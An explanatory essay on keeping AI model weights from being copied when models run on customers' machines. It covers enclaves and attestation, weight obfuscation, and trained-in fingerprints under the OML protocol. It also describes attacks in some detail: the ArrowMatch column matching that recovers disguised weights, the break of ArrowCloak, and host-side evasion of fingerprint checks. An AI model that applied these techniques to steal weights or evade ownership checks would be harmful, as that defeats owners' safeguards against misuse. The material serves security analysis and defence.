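Running a model on its owner's servers and returning only text gives the weights some protection. But some customers want the model on machines they control, such as a bank's data centre, a national cloud or a phone, so the owner has to hand the weights to someone who could copy them. To prevent copying, the owner can encrypt the weights with ordinary cryptography and let only trusted hardware decrypt them, or disguise the weights so that an untrusted graphics processor can compute with them without exposing the originals.

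Neither method stops the customer from querying the model. At best, each limits the customer to the same access as a client of an online service, who can still try to extract weights through queries or train a copy on the answers.

### Enclaves and attestation

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists three properties of a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave:

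- The hardware isolates its memory, so even the operating system can't read it.
- Debugging tools don't work inside it.
- It can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running.

For attestation, a security chip hashes each piece of software as the machine starts and combines the hashes into one measurement, which the hardware signs. The sensitivity of hashes to tiny changes is useful here because the program should be identical on every machine, though it makes hashes awkward for activations. Conventional encryption works for the weights because a stored weights file is an exact string of bits. After decryption, the model runs inside the enclave in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding affects neither the encryption nor the attestation.

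### How the Weight Custody Manifest releases a key

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for deciding which machines may decrypt a model. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* quotes an OPAQUE executive as saying that it "protects the model from the customer". The exchange works roughly as follows:

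1. The builder encrypts the weights and approves the conditions under which a machine may decrypt them.
2. The program that will run the model starts on the customer's machine and asks a key broker for a challenge, a value that the broker uses only once.
3. The processor signs a statement that ties together the challenge, the measurement of the program and a transport key for this launch. If the conditions require it, the graphics processor provides evidence too.
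4. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates behind them, whether anyone has revoked those certificates, and whether the statement is fresh.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this program can open it. Otherwise it sends no key.

Each part of the signed statement blocks a different attack. Without the challenge, a customer could reuse an old statement from before they tampered with the machine. Without the measurement, they could run a program that copies the weights to disk. Without the transport key, whoever operates the machine could read the decryption key on its way to the enclave. The builder can also withdraw access later, but this doesn't remove copies of the weights that someone has already made.

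The release is a developer preview, and its public demonstration proves little about hardware. It runs the broker and the customer's program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests check the protocol's logic against synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows that a builder's copy of the code follows the protocol's rules, but not that a particular machine keeps its memory secret. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds.

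### Trusting the program

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to inspect its source code. The parties also need to confirm that the running program was built from that source. If the build is fully reproducible, each party can compile the program and compare the result bit for bit. OPAQUE reports that two independent builds of its software library matched across 5,948 files.

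If someone finds a flaw in an old version of an enclave program and the broker still accepts that version's measurement, an attacker can start it, pass attestation and then exploit the flaw. If the key service runs in an ordinary cloud account, an attacker who takes over the administrator's account could also edit the rule that restricts decryption to the enclave. The report cites a recommendation from the research organisation RAND that, for the models that would be most dangerous if stolen, the key should be created inside the enclave and stay there.

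Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design that keeps the trusted program small. A loader on a separate virtual machine decrypts the data, sends it to the accelerator and encrypts the results. The loader looks like an accelerator to the rest of the inference server. The loader runs only programs signed by a build server, which requires several engineers to review the code. Engineers can therefore change the rest of the server often without putting the weights at risk, as long as the loader and the code it accepts are correct.

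Anthropic called this early research and made no commitment to a product. The design also relied on hosting companies for physical security, because sharing encrypted memory between a processor and an accelerator was not yet well established. That may be acceptable when a large cloud company hosts the model under contract, but it would not work if the model's owner wants to protect the weights from the customer who owns the machine.

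### Enclaves in graphics processors

The H100 can itself act as an enclave, keeping unencrypted weights only in its own protected memory. Cheng and colleagues' 2024 paper on OML, which states that the only enclaves on the market were in central processors, is out of date on this point. In March 2026, Corvex announced early availability of a service that protects weights in this way on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and on the Blackwell chips that followed.

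The old statement is still close to the truth for personal devices. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) described enclaves in graphics processors as "not widely commercially available" and noted that most designs need hardware and firmware changes that existing chips can't receive. If the accelerator has no enclave, the owner can reserve it for use by a CPU's enclave, but the weights then travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this arrangement is not airtight.

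Large models are split across several GPUs, so the links between chips also need protection. CoreWeave, a cloud company, plans to extend Nvidia's protection across CPUs, GPUs and the NVLink connections between them, starting with selected machines.

### Physical attacks

Enclaves protect best against an attacker who controls the machine's software. An attacker with physical access can also read memory chips soon after cutting the power (a cold boot attack) or use side-channel attacks. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and Help Net Security notes that OPAQUE refers to this work and does not claim to have solved the problem.

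An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can sign a false statement that an approved program is running in an approved enclave. Because the signature is valid, the broker cannot detect that the statement is false and releases the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine. The manufacturer can revoke the signing key's certificate only after someone notices the theft, and the attacker needs just one successful request to obtain the weights.

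Corvex's protection is only as strong as the secrecy of a key inside a chip, even if the encryption is as strong as AES. A customer who owns the chip can spend months trying to extract the key without anyone watching, so Corvex goes much too far in calling the protection "a certainty" in its announcement.

### Disguising the weights

A phone or home computer often has only a slow enclave in its central processor. Running a whole model there takes too long, so many researchers split the work. The enclave handles the light operations, and an ordinary graphics processor does the matrix multiplications with disguised weights. They call this weight obfuscation. It is less ambitious than general program obfuscation because the enclave still does part of the computation.

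Suppose a layer has two columns of weights, (3, 4) and (5, −1), and its input is (2, 1). The correct outputs are 2·3 + 1·4 = 10 and 2·5 − 1·1 = 9.

- The owner doubles the first column, triples the second and swaps them. The graphics processor receives (15, −3) and (6, 8).
- It computes 27 and 20 and sends them to the enclave.
- The enclave knows the secret factors and order. It divides by 3 and 2, swaps the results and gets 10 and 9.

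For a layer with n inputs and n outputs, the multiplication takes n² steps per token, while undoing the disguise takes about n. At a width of 768, as in the smallest GPT-2, the graphics processor does several hundred times as much work as the enclave.

The enclave also adds random noise to the inputs and removes its effect from the results, so the graphics processor never receives the real activations. Computing that effect from scratch would take as much work as the multiplication itself, so some systems compute it in advance. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines weaknesses of this approach.

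### Matching directions

Scaling a column changes its length but not its direction, and reordering changes neither. This is enough to break the disguise if the owner built the private model by fine-tuning a public one. Suppose the public model's version of the column (3, 4) is (3.1, 3.9). The attacker compares it with each disguised column by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones:

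- For (6, 8), it is (6 × 3.1 + 8 × 3.9)/(10 × 4.982) = 0.9996.
- For (15, −3), it is 0.46.

So (6, 8) is the disguised version of (3, 4). The public column has length 4.982 and the disguised column has length 10, so the attacker multiplies (6, 8) by 0.4982 and gets about (2.99, 3.99). This is much closer to the private weights than the public column was.

Wang and colleagues call their version of this attack ArrowMatch. It works because fine-tuning has to preserve most of what the public model learned. In their tests on three models, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between a private column and its public original was 0.0006. The average distance was 0.80 to the next closest public column and 0.995 to a random one. Real columns have hundreds of entries, and in that many dimensions unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

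After matching the columns and estimating their lengths, the attacker briefly trains the recovered model on less than 1% as much data as the owner used. Wang and colleagues tested five published disguises on four models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights. They recovered at least 99.98% of the column positions and, after this training, the lengths to within 2%. The table gives the stolen copy's accuracy in four of their twelve tests. ArrowCloak is the defence they propose.

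| Model and task | Whole model in the enclave | Five earlier disguises | No protection | ArrowCloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, 100 kinds of image | 44.1% | 86.8–89.9% | 92.8% | 55.2% |
| BERT-Base, sentence relations | 56.5% | 82.7–83.6% | 83.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT2-Base, sentence relations | 42.6% | 73.3–81.2% | 81.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT2-XL, film review sentiment | 67.0% | 94.7–95.2% | 95.0% | 60.2% |

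An attacker can train a copy of the model on its answers even when the whole model is in the enclave. The first column of figures shows the accuracy of these copies. A disguise should keep the attacker's accuracy near that level, but the five earlier disguises did little better than no protection.

Designers had tested their schemes by training copies directly from the disguised weights. On the image task, these copies reached only 1% to 5% accuracy, worse than ignoring the weights, so the disguises looked strong. TSQP, one of the five schemes, also trained the private model to differ from the public one. But it couldn't change the weights much without losing accuracy, and ArrowMatch still reached 86.8% on the image task.

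The attack needs the public original. Wang and colleagues say that simple disguises may still work for a model trained from scratch. That could include the most valuable models, but training from scratch only rules out this attack, and the disguises would still lack a security proof.

### ArrowCloak and its reply

ArrowCloak also changes the columns' directions by adding multiples of a secret vector v to the scaled columns. This vector is a secret mixture of the layer's columns. For example, if v = (−12, 7), the owner can disguise (3, 4) as 2 × (3, 4) + (−12, 7) = (−6, 15). This lowers the column's cosine similarity with the public (3.1, 3.9) from 0.9996 to 0.50. For the input (2, 1), the graphics processor returns 3. The enclave computes the contribution of v, which is −17, subtracts it to get 20, and halves that to get the correct 10. The enclave computes v's contribution only once per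 token for all the layer's columns, so the extra work stays small.

Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did only 10% better on average than an attacker who sees only the model's answers. The average cosine distance between disguised columns and their originals rose to about 0.90, compared with 1.00 for random columns, so ArrowCloak hid most, but not all, of the columns' direction.

Wang and colleagues also argue that ArrowCloak's security depends on the hardness of learning with errors (LWE), the problem behind CKKS and other lattice encryption. They write the public weights as the disguised weights times a secret matrix, plus an error, which is the difference made by fine-tuning. This equation has the form of an LWE problem, and the errors passed a statistical test for a normal distribution.

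The argument has several gaps:

- It runs in the wrong direction. It shows that someone who could solve LWE could break ArrowCloak, whereas a reduction has to show the reverse.
- LWE assumes independent random errors, whereas the changes from fine-tuning have a pattern. To explain why directions survive, Wang and colleagues themselves cite evidence that a few underlying directions account for most of these changes.
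- The secret matrix isn't a general one. For a layer of width 768, it depends on about 2,300 secret numbers and an ordering, while a general matrix of that size has about 590,000 entries.

The size of the errors doesn't help either. Wang and colleagues check that it exceeds a threshold of about 55 after they convert the weights to integers, but a larger conversion factor enlarges any error without making the secret harder to find.

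In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* announced a break of ArrowCloak "through Low-Rank Structure". ArrowCloak adds a multiple of the same vector v to each column of a layer's weight matrix, so the additions form a matrix of rank one. This is dangerous because an attacker who found the direction of v could remove that component from every column at once and compare what was left with the public model. Changing the keys regularly, as Wang and colleagues suggest, would not protect a copy that the attacker had already saved.

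Other designs also rely on structured masks. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) hides the weights with a dense mask built from low-rank factors. The attack on ArrowCloak doesn't automatically break LoRO, but it is a reason to examine the mask's structure before trusting it. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes the field's methods as algebraic tricks that designers combine heuristically. One method it lists alters only about 0.002% of the weights and keeps their original values in the enclave.

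### A mask made from chaos

*Keyed Chaotic Dynamics for Privacy-Preserving Neural Inference* (Fagan, 2025) proposes a continuous scheme that borrows more explicitly from cryptography. It masks a model's inputs and outputs, not its weights. The client and server hash a shared key with a nonce, a public value that changes for each input. The hash determines a network of simple equations, which both parties run for a number of steps. The final values form a mask S. The client sends the input X as X + S, and the server computes the same mask and subtracts it.

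The equations are chaotic, meaning tiny differences in their starting values grow quickly. One of Fagan's options is the logistic map, which replaces x with r·x·(1 − x). With r = 4, starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 become 0.45 and 0.72 after eight steps. Fagan compares this sensitivity with that of AES.

Sensitivity is necessary but not sufficient for a secure cipher. Fagan offers no proof or reduction to a hard problem, arguing instead that the mask is complicated and would be impractical to reconstruct without the key. Fagan acknowledges in the preprint that the scheme does not meet formal definitions of indistinguishability, that it should not replace conventional encryption, and that experiments were still under way.

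In a finite field, adding a uniformly random mask hides a number completely, as when two servers hold shares of a secret. But no uniform distribution exists over all the real numbers. The logistic map produces values between 0 and 1, so if the scheme adds them without rescaling, anyone who sees a masked value of 7.4 knows the original was between 6.4 and 7.4. A larger mask hides more, but the server loses precision when it subtracts the mask.

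Chaos also amplifies rounding differences. With r = 4, a small difference roughly doubles at each step, so a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ can become as large as the mask after about 53 steps. If the client's and the server's processors round differently, they may compute different masks, and the server then recovers the wrong input. The scheme already uses SHA-256, a standard hash, to process the key. A standard cipher could turn that key into a mask for the exact bits of the input, which would avoid the rounding problem, and cryptanalysts have studied standard ciphers for decades.

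### What each choice costs

On an Intel processor with an older graphics card, Wang and colleagues ran GPT2-XL entirely inside the enclave in 23.3 seconds per input. ArrowCloak took 6.4 seconds, and a split design with no protection for the weights took 4.3. Averaged over the models, 41% of ArrowCloak's time went to undoing the disguise and 16% to computation on the graphics processor. Xiong reports a much larger gap, in which LoRO took 1.49 times the baseline delay and a model wholly inside the enclave took 112 times. The two groups used different baselines, so their ratios aren't comparable.

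Stronger mixing reduces this advantage. GroupCover multiplies groups of columns by secret matrices, which hides their directions but leaves much more work for the enclave. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues (a different group from the one behind ArrowMatch), describes existing schemes as either slow with security guarantees or fast but insecure, and proposes a framework meant to avoid this tradeoff.

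An enclave in the graphics processor avoids that choice, because the chip decrypts the weights and computes on them normally. The main drawback is that the owner has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the loader program and the key broker, and no mathematical proof covers the physical chip. Homomorphic encryption could remove the need to trust the hardware, but it currently makes inference about a thousand times slower or worse.

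For a data centre whose operator has a contract and a reputation to lose, an enclave is a better option today than disguising the weights. It leaves few secrets to protect, and the owner can refuse keys to a machine with a known flaw. A disguise may still discourage casual copying on phones. Neither justifies giving a customer a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, because a single theft cannot be undone. The owner could then only try to recognise the copy by a mark trained into the model before its release.

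## Fingerprints trained into openly released models

The OML project addresses a case the last defence does not cover, in which the customer already holds the weights. Its goals include payment for the owner and loyalty, which *OML and the Sentient Protocol* defines as a model refusing uses that conflict with the owner's values. The first version, OML 1.0, is designed to detect unpaid use and make it expensive, not to prevent it.

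A model's owner can try to prevent unpaid use by putting a signature check in front of the model. The owner signs each paid query, and the program runs the model only if the signature is valid. Nobody can forge the signature, but a customer who has the weights can delete the check, even if it is built into the network by Shamir's method. Trusted hardware can keep the check in place, but only on machines that have it.

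### The protocol

Before releasing a model, the owner fine-tunes it on its fingerprints, the secret pairs of key and response. Each key is a prompt, and each response is one that other models would be unlikely to give. Oh and colleagues describe the rest of the protocol roughly as follows:

1. A host, such as a company that wants to offer the model to its users, signs a licence, deposits collateral and receives a fingerprinted copy.
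2. For every user query, the host asks Sentient's platform for a permission string, which is a digital signature on that query. The platform uses these requests to bill the host.
3. Provers pose as ordinary users and send keys to the host's service.
4. A prover reports the key and the reply to the platform. If the host has a permission string for that query, it has paid and nothing happens. If it has none and the reply matches the fingerprint, the host loses its collateral.

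The permission string protects an honest host, because only the platform could have signed it. This part of the protocol is ordinary cryptography. The platform sees every query it signs, so running the model locally does not keep users' prompts private. The platform could sign a hash of the query instead, but it could still guess short or common prompts from their hashes.

Provers can test only services that they can use. A company that runs the model for its own staff may never receive a key.

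Oh and colleagues want to protect a model's values in the same way. Suppose a host takes a model that supports free speech and retrains it to refuse political questions. The provers would use fingerprints to show which model the service uses, and then show that its values have changed. There is no exact test for a change in values, so a penalty would depend partly on someone's judgement.

### How many fingerprints fit

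Cheng and colleagues set four criteria for fingerprints. The model should stay about as useful as before (utility), a response should reliably show that a host used the model (proof of usage), the model should hold many fingerprints (scalability), and hosts should not be able to remove or bypass them (robustness). Fingerprint capacity, as Oh and colleagues define it, is the number of fingerprints that fine-tuning can add without significantly harming the model's original abilities.

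Cheng and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights. Training on unnatural keys, which are made of random tokens, reduced the model's utility only slightly, probably because the keys are so unlike ordinary text that learning them changes little else. But a host can easily recognise and refuse them. Natural keys are harder to filter out, but training on them did more damage to the model's utility. Averaging the weights during training reduced this damage enough to fit about 1,024 fingerprints.

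Weight averaging pulls the model back towards the original after each training step. If a step moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.58, and the two values are weighted equally, the new weight is 0.54. The owner can also mix ordinary text into the training data, or add new parameters that learn only the fingerprints. Oh et al. got the best results by combining mixed data with one of the other two methods.

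The response matters as well as the key. Suppose the key asks for a city to visit in Italy, and the model's probabilities are 50% for Rome, 25% for Florence, 15% for Venice and 4% for Bologna. Training the model to answer "Rome" would prove nothing, since that is already its most likely answer, while "trombone" would be very distinctive but require a large change to the model. To avoid both problems, Oh and colleagues choose a response just outside the group of likely answers, here Bologna, and call this perinucleus sampling. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery et al., 2025) describes the method at length.

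This fits more fingerprints into the model but makes each match less certain. If an unrelated model also had a 4% chance of answering "Bologna", one match would be weak evidence. Five matches from five such keys would happen by chance about once in ten million tries, if the matches were independent.

Oh and colleagues say that earlier methods could add at most about 100 fingerprints, and that theirs can add tens of thousands. The new fingerprints also survive further training better. After a fine-tuning attack, 4,000 fingerprints made with perinucleus sampling remained, compared with fewer than 100 made by pairing English phrases at random. The paper also describes simulating the attack during training so that the model learns fingerprints that persist.

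### The key budget

Because each key works only once, a supply of 1,024 keys at three checks a day lasts

1,024 / 3 ≈ 341 days.

With 4,000 surviving keys, it would last about 3.7 years. Either lifetime may be enough for a fixed-term licence, and OML considers such transitory security sufficient. But three checks a day is very few for a service that answers millions of queries, and doubling the rate halves the fingerprints' life.

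Oh and colleagues propose reusable "functional fingerprints" to avoid this limit. The owner secretly marks some words as red and others as green. The owner then trains the model to give one response if a key contains more green words than red, and another otherwise. A key with three green words and two red ones would trigger the first response. The owner can write new keys indefinitely because the model has learned a rule. Oh and colleagues report a successful test of this idea. However, a host that discovers the rule defeats all the keys at once.

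### Hosts that compare copies

If every host receives different fingerprints, hosts can find them by comparing copies. The copies give similar answers to ordinary questions, but only one host's copy gives an odd response to that host's key. A coalition of hosts can send each query to all its copies and discard any answer that stands out.

The defence is to give each fingerprint to a random selection of hosts, so that some fingerprints are common to the whole coalition. Suppose the owner has a pool of 2,048 fingerprints and includes each one in a copy with probability ½. A copy then holds about 1,024, and K colluding hosts have about 2,048/2ᴷ in common:

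| Colluding hosts | Fingerprints they all hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | 512 |
| 4 | 128 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 2 |

Colluding hosts can't find a fingerprint by comparing their copies if all the copies contain it. If six hosts collude and 32 fingerprints still produce their responses, the owner can look for hosts whose copies contain all 32. An innocent host's copy would contain all 32 with probability 2⁻³², about one in four billion. With ten colluders, only two fingerprints remain, and a quarter of innocent hosts would also have both.

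To find the 32 working fingerprints, the owner may have to send all 2,048 keys, which would take almost two years at three a day. Using the same keys for several hosts also conflicts with using each key only once, because hosts that communicate can tell each other which keys they have received. The owner could send the same key to all hosts at about the same time.

The calculation assumes the coalition returns any answer that all its copies give. The calculation fails if the coalition also has a similar model without fingerprints, because then no fingerprint response is unanimous. Such a model is often easy to find, since many released models are fine-tuned versions of public ones. A different mixing strategy could also defeat the simple rule for identifying hosts, in which case the owner would need a more elaborate code.

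*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) considers a later version of this problem, in which an attacker runs several fingerprinted models together without knowing any of their keys. The attacker wants every fingerprint check to fail and the combination to perform at least as well as its best member.

Colluders can also merge their copies' weights into a single model. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that traitor-tracing codes, the traditional way to identify colluders, may need more bits than model fingerprints can carry and work only after the copies have been merged. Its own method makes the merged model unusable. This might not stop hosts who leave their copies intact and only compare outputs.

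### A limit based on sample complexity

Cheng and colleagues also outline a mixed construction that combines different kinds of protection. Its security is based on sample complexity, the number of examples needed to learn a function to a given accuracy. For example, two exact points determine a straight line, and d + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree d.

Customers can train a copy of a model on its answers, even if the weights stay secret. Strong but slow protection, such as encryption, is therefore most valuable before they have collected enough answers to do so. After that, it adds much less, and the owner might as well use something faster.

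Learning theory often shows that a certain number of examples is enough to learn a task, but a security claim requires a number below which every attacker fails. An attacker who starts from a good public model and chooses informative questions may need far fewer examples than one who starts from nothing. Nobody has established such a minimum for a modern language model, so designers can use sample complexity to think about the problem, but not yet to choose a setting.

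### Tests against hosts that adapt

Early tests of fingerprint robustness mostly covered ordinary changes, such as further training, quantisation or a different system prompt. A dishonest host can also change the output that the user receives, an attack missing from the three that Oh and colleagues list (added prompts, fine-tuning and coalitions).

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tests ten fingerprinting schemes against a simulated host. The group includes Oh and Viswanath, who helped design OML, and one of the schemes is their own perinucleus method. The host has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret keys. The paper also assumes the host has no other model of the same quality, because it could then use that one instead.

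The tests used Llama and Qwen models with about one to eight billion weights, containing 16 or 128 fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues measured utility loss as the relative drop in average accuracy on four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, science and general knowledge. If a scheme has a check that also accepts a response appearing later in the reply, the table gives the results for that check.

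| Scheme | Fingerprint checks evaded | Loss of utility |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprints | 100% | Under 5% |
| Perinucleus | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | 95% | Under 6% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | 100% | Under 10% |
| FPEdit | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF, on Qwen | Almost 95% | Almost none |
| EditMF, on Llama | About 70% | Minimal |
| ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint | Up to 100% | Little or none |
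| Domain-specific watermarks | 65% | 8% |

According to the abstract, the attacks bypass all ten schemes "completely", which is too strong for EditMF and the watermark scheme. But the result for perinucleus fingerprints is a problem for OML 1.0. The fingerprints are still in the weights, and the host has only kept them from appearing in the model's output.

Nasery and colleagues trace the failures to four weaknesses. Many schemes look for one memorised response, which the model often gives with unusually high confidence. Some keys don't look like anything a user would write. In the watermark scheme, the responses share statistical patterns that also appear in ordinary answers. EditMF did better on Llama partly because the owner could ask the same question in several ways.

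They recommend natural keys, responses that don't stand out in the model's probabilities, checks that don't rely on exact memorisation, and fingerprints that are independent of each other. The last recommendation is hard to reconcile with functional fingerprints, which all follow one rule. The tests did not cover reasoning models or models that use tools, where altering an answer might reduce utility by a different amount.

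The 100% figure for perinucleus fingerprints is also somewhat uncertain because the main result comes from models with 16 fingerprints each. If none of 16 independent checks works, the true rate at which fingerprints still work could still be as high as about 17%. A rate of 1% would matter to an owner with many keys, because 1,024 keys would produce about ten matches. But the owner would then have to show that an unrelated model would not produce ten matches by accident.

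### Detection and penalty

Oh and colleagues call OML 1.0 optimistic, meaning that it lets hosts run the model freely and relies on the fear of losing collateral to make them comply. They argue that this fear is enough, and they call the resulting access "semi-open" because a host must sign an agreement first.

The argument works well if fingerprints usually appear when a prover asks for them. Suppose a host skips the permission step for 10% of its queries, and 70% of fingerprints still work. Each check then has a 7% chance of catching the host. After 30 days with three checks a day, the chance of at least one detection is

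1 − 0.93⁹⁰ ≈ 99.9%.

If the host hides all but 1% of the responses, each check has a 0.1% chance of catching it, and the chance of catching it within 30 days falls to about 9%. Larger collateral can make up for a low chance of detection, but not for a zero chance. A host that can recognise likely keys doesn't have to hide the responses, because it could request permission for those queries and not pay for the rest.

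A penalty also applies only to people who have deposited collateral. If a host passes its copy to a stranger, the owner has to use the copy's fingerprints to trace it back to the host. An owner can recover unpaid fees from the collateral, but money does little to repair the damage if someone has used a model for a serious crime. The case for using OML 1.0 to charge commercial hosts is therefore much stronger than the case for using it to enforce the safety side of loyalty.

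### False accusations

Only parts of OML 1.0 have the guarantees cryptographers expect. Forging a permission string is as hard as forging the underlying signature. A mathematical argument supports the defence against coalitions, but it relies on assumptions about how the colluders behave. Only experiments support the claims that a model can hold a given number of fingerprints, that the fingerprints survive training, and that other models don't give the same responses.

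A simpler problem is that a prover can fabricate an accusation. The prover submits a key and a response, but anyone who knows the fingerprint can write down both without contacting the host. The pair proves that the prover knows the secret, but not that the host sent the reply. Without further evidence, such as replies signed by the host or simultaneous tests by several independent provers, honest hosts have to trust the platform and its provers.

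Even a genuine reply is convincing only if an independent model would not have given it. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes a false claim attack in which a dishonest developer finds prompts that draw the same response from many unrelated models. The developer registers these as a fingerprint with a trusted third party, and later claims to own a model that someone else trained. The registration timestamp doesn't help the victim, because the false fingerprint is older than the victim's model. In one attack in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), the accuser first trains a set of models, including copies of its own model and independent ones.

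Chain & Hash, one of the schemes in the table, uses a hash to limit the owner's choice of fingerprint answers. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024), the owner prepares ten questions, and the hash selects each answer from 256 candidates. The owner proves its claim if the model gives at least two of the ten answers. If each question produces its answer 90% of the time, a genuine owner will almost never fail.

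If an unrelated model had a 1 in 256 chance of matching each answer, it would match at least two about once in 1,500 attempts. The paper notes that the real chance may be much lower, because a model can answer with any token in its vocabulary. But a dishonest claimant could choose candidates that the model is likely to use, then keep changing the questions until the hash selected two matching answers. Unless another rule limits the number of attempts, odds of 1 in 1,500 offer little protection.

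Requiring eight of the ten answers to match, instead of two, would reduce the chance of passing by accident to about 2 in 10¹⁸, and a genuine owner would still succeed 93% of the time. But it would also make evasion easier, since a host would have to hide only three answers. When two people claim the same model, Chain & Hash favours whoever can show a fingerprint in the earliest public version.

*iSeal* (2025) derives the fingerprint from a private key held outside the model and lets a judge assign the test queries. A thief who has only the weights should be unable to reproduce the fingerprint, and an accuser can't choose convenient questions. This moves some of the trust from the accuser to the judge, which seems reasonable if the penalty is large. Nasery and colleagues did not include *iSeal* in their tests because it appeared two months later.

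### Use so far

Sentient has released a fingerprinted model called Dobby. Its model card, SentientAGI's *Dobby Mini Leashed Llama 3.1 8B*, describes it as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to favour personal freedom and cryptocurrency. The download page, SentientAGI's *Dobby-Mini-Leashed-Llama-3.1-8B*, is tagged "loyal AI" and "fingerprint".

Dobby's fingerprints do less than the full protocol. According to Oh and colleagues, they let the model's owners recognise its descendants, while counting and charging for individual queries was to come later. Members of the community that owns Dobby share the fingerprints, so any of them can check a suspicious model. The fingerprints are hard to keep secret, because a dishonest host could join the community. The original Llama is also public, so a host can compare Dobby with an unmarked model.

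By 2026, Sentient's main product was a network of models, agents and data sources called the GRID. Blockworks' *Sentient Token Transparency Filing* lists the uses of Sentient's token as backing contributions to the network, choosing representatives, paying for services and voting on rewards. It does not list collateral from model hosts, which suggests the penalty system has not become central to the network. The Sentient Foundation (2026), a nonprofit launched in February to promote open AI, presents Dobby simply as an open-source model from its sister organisation, Sentient Labs.

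Oh and colleagues plan a second version, OML 2.0, in which anyone could download a model but could run it only with the owner's signature on each prompt. No agreement or collateral would be needed. The signature check would have to be inseparable from the model's useful computation, so that deleting the check also destroyed the model. Fingerprints alone cannot do this, because the model still works when a host ignores them. The team has proposed initial ideas for combining cryptography with AI methods to achieve it.
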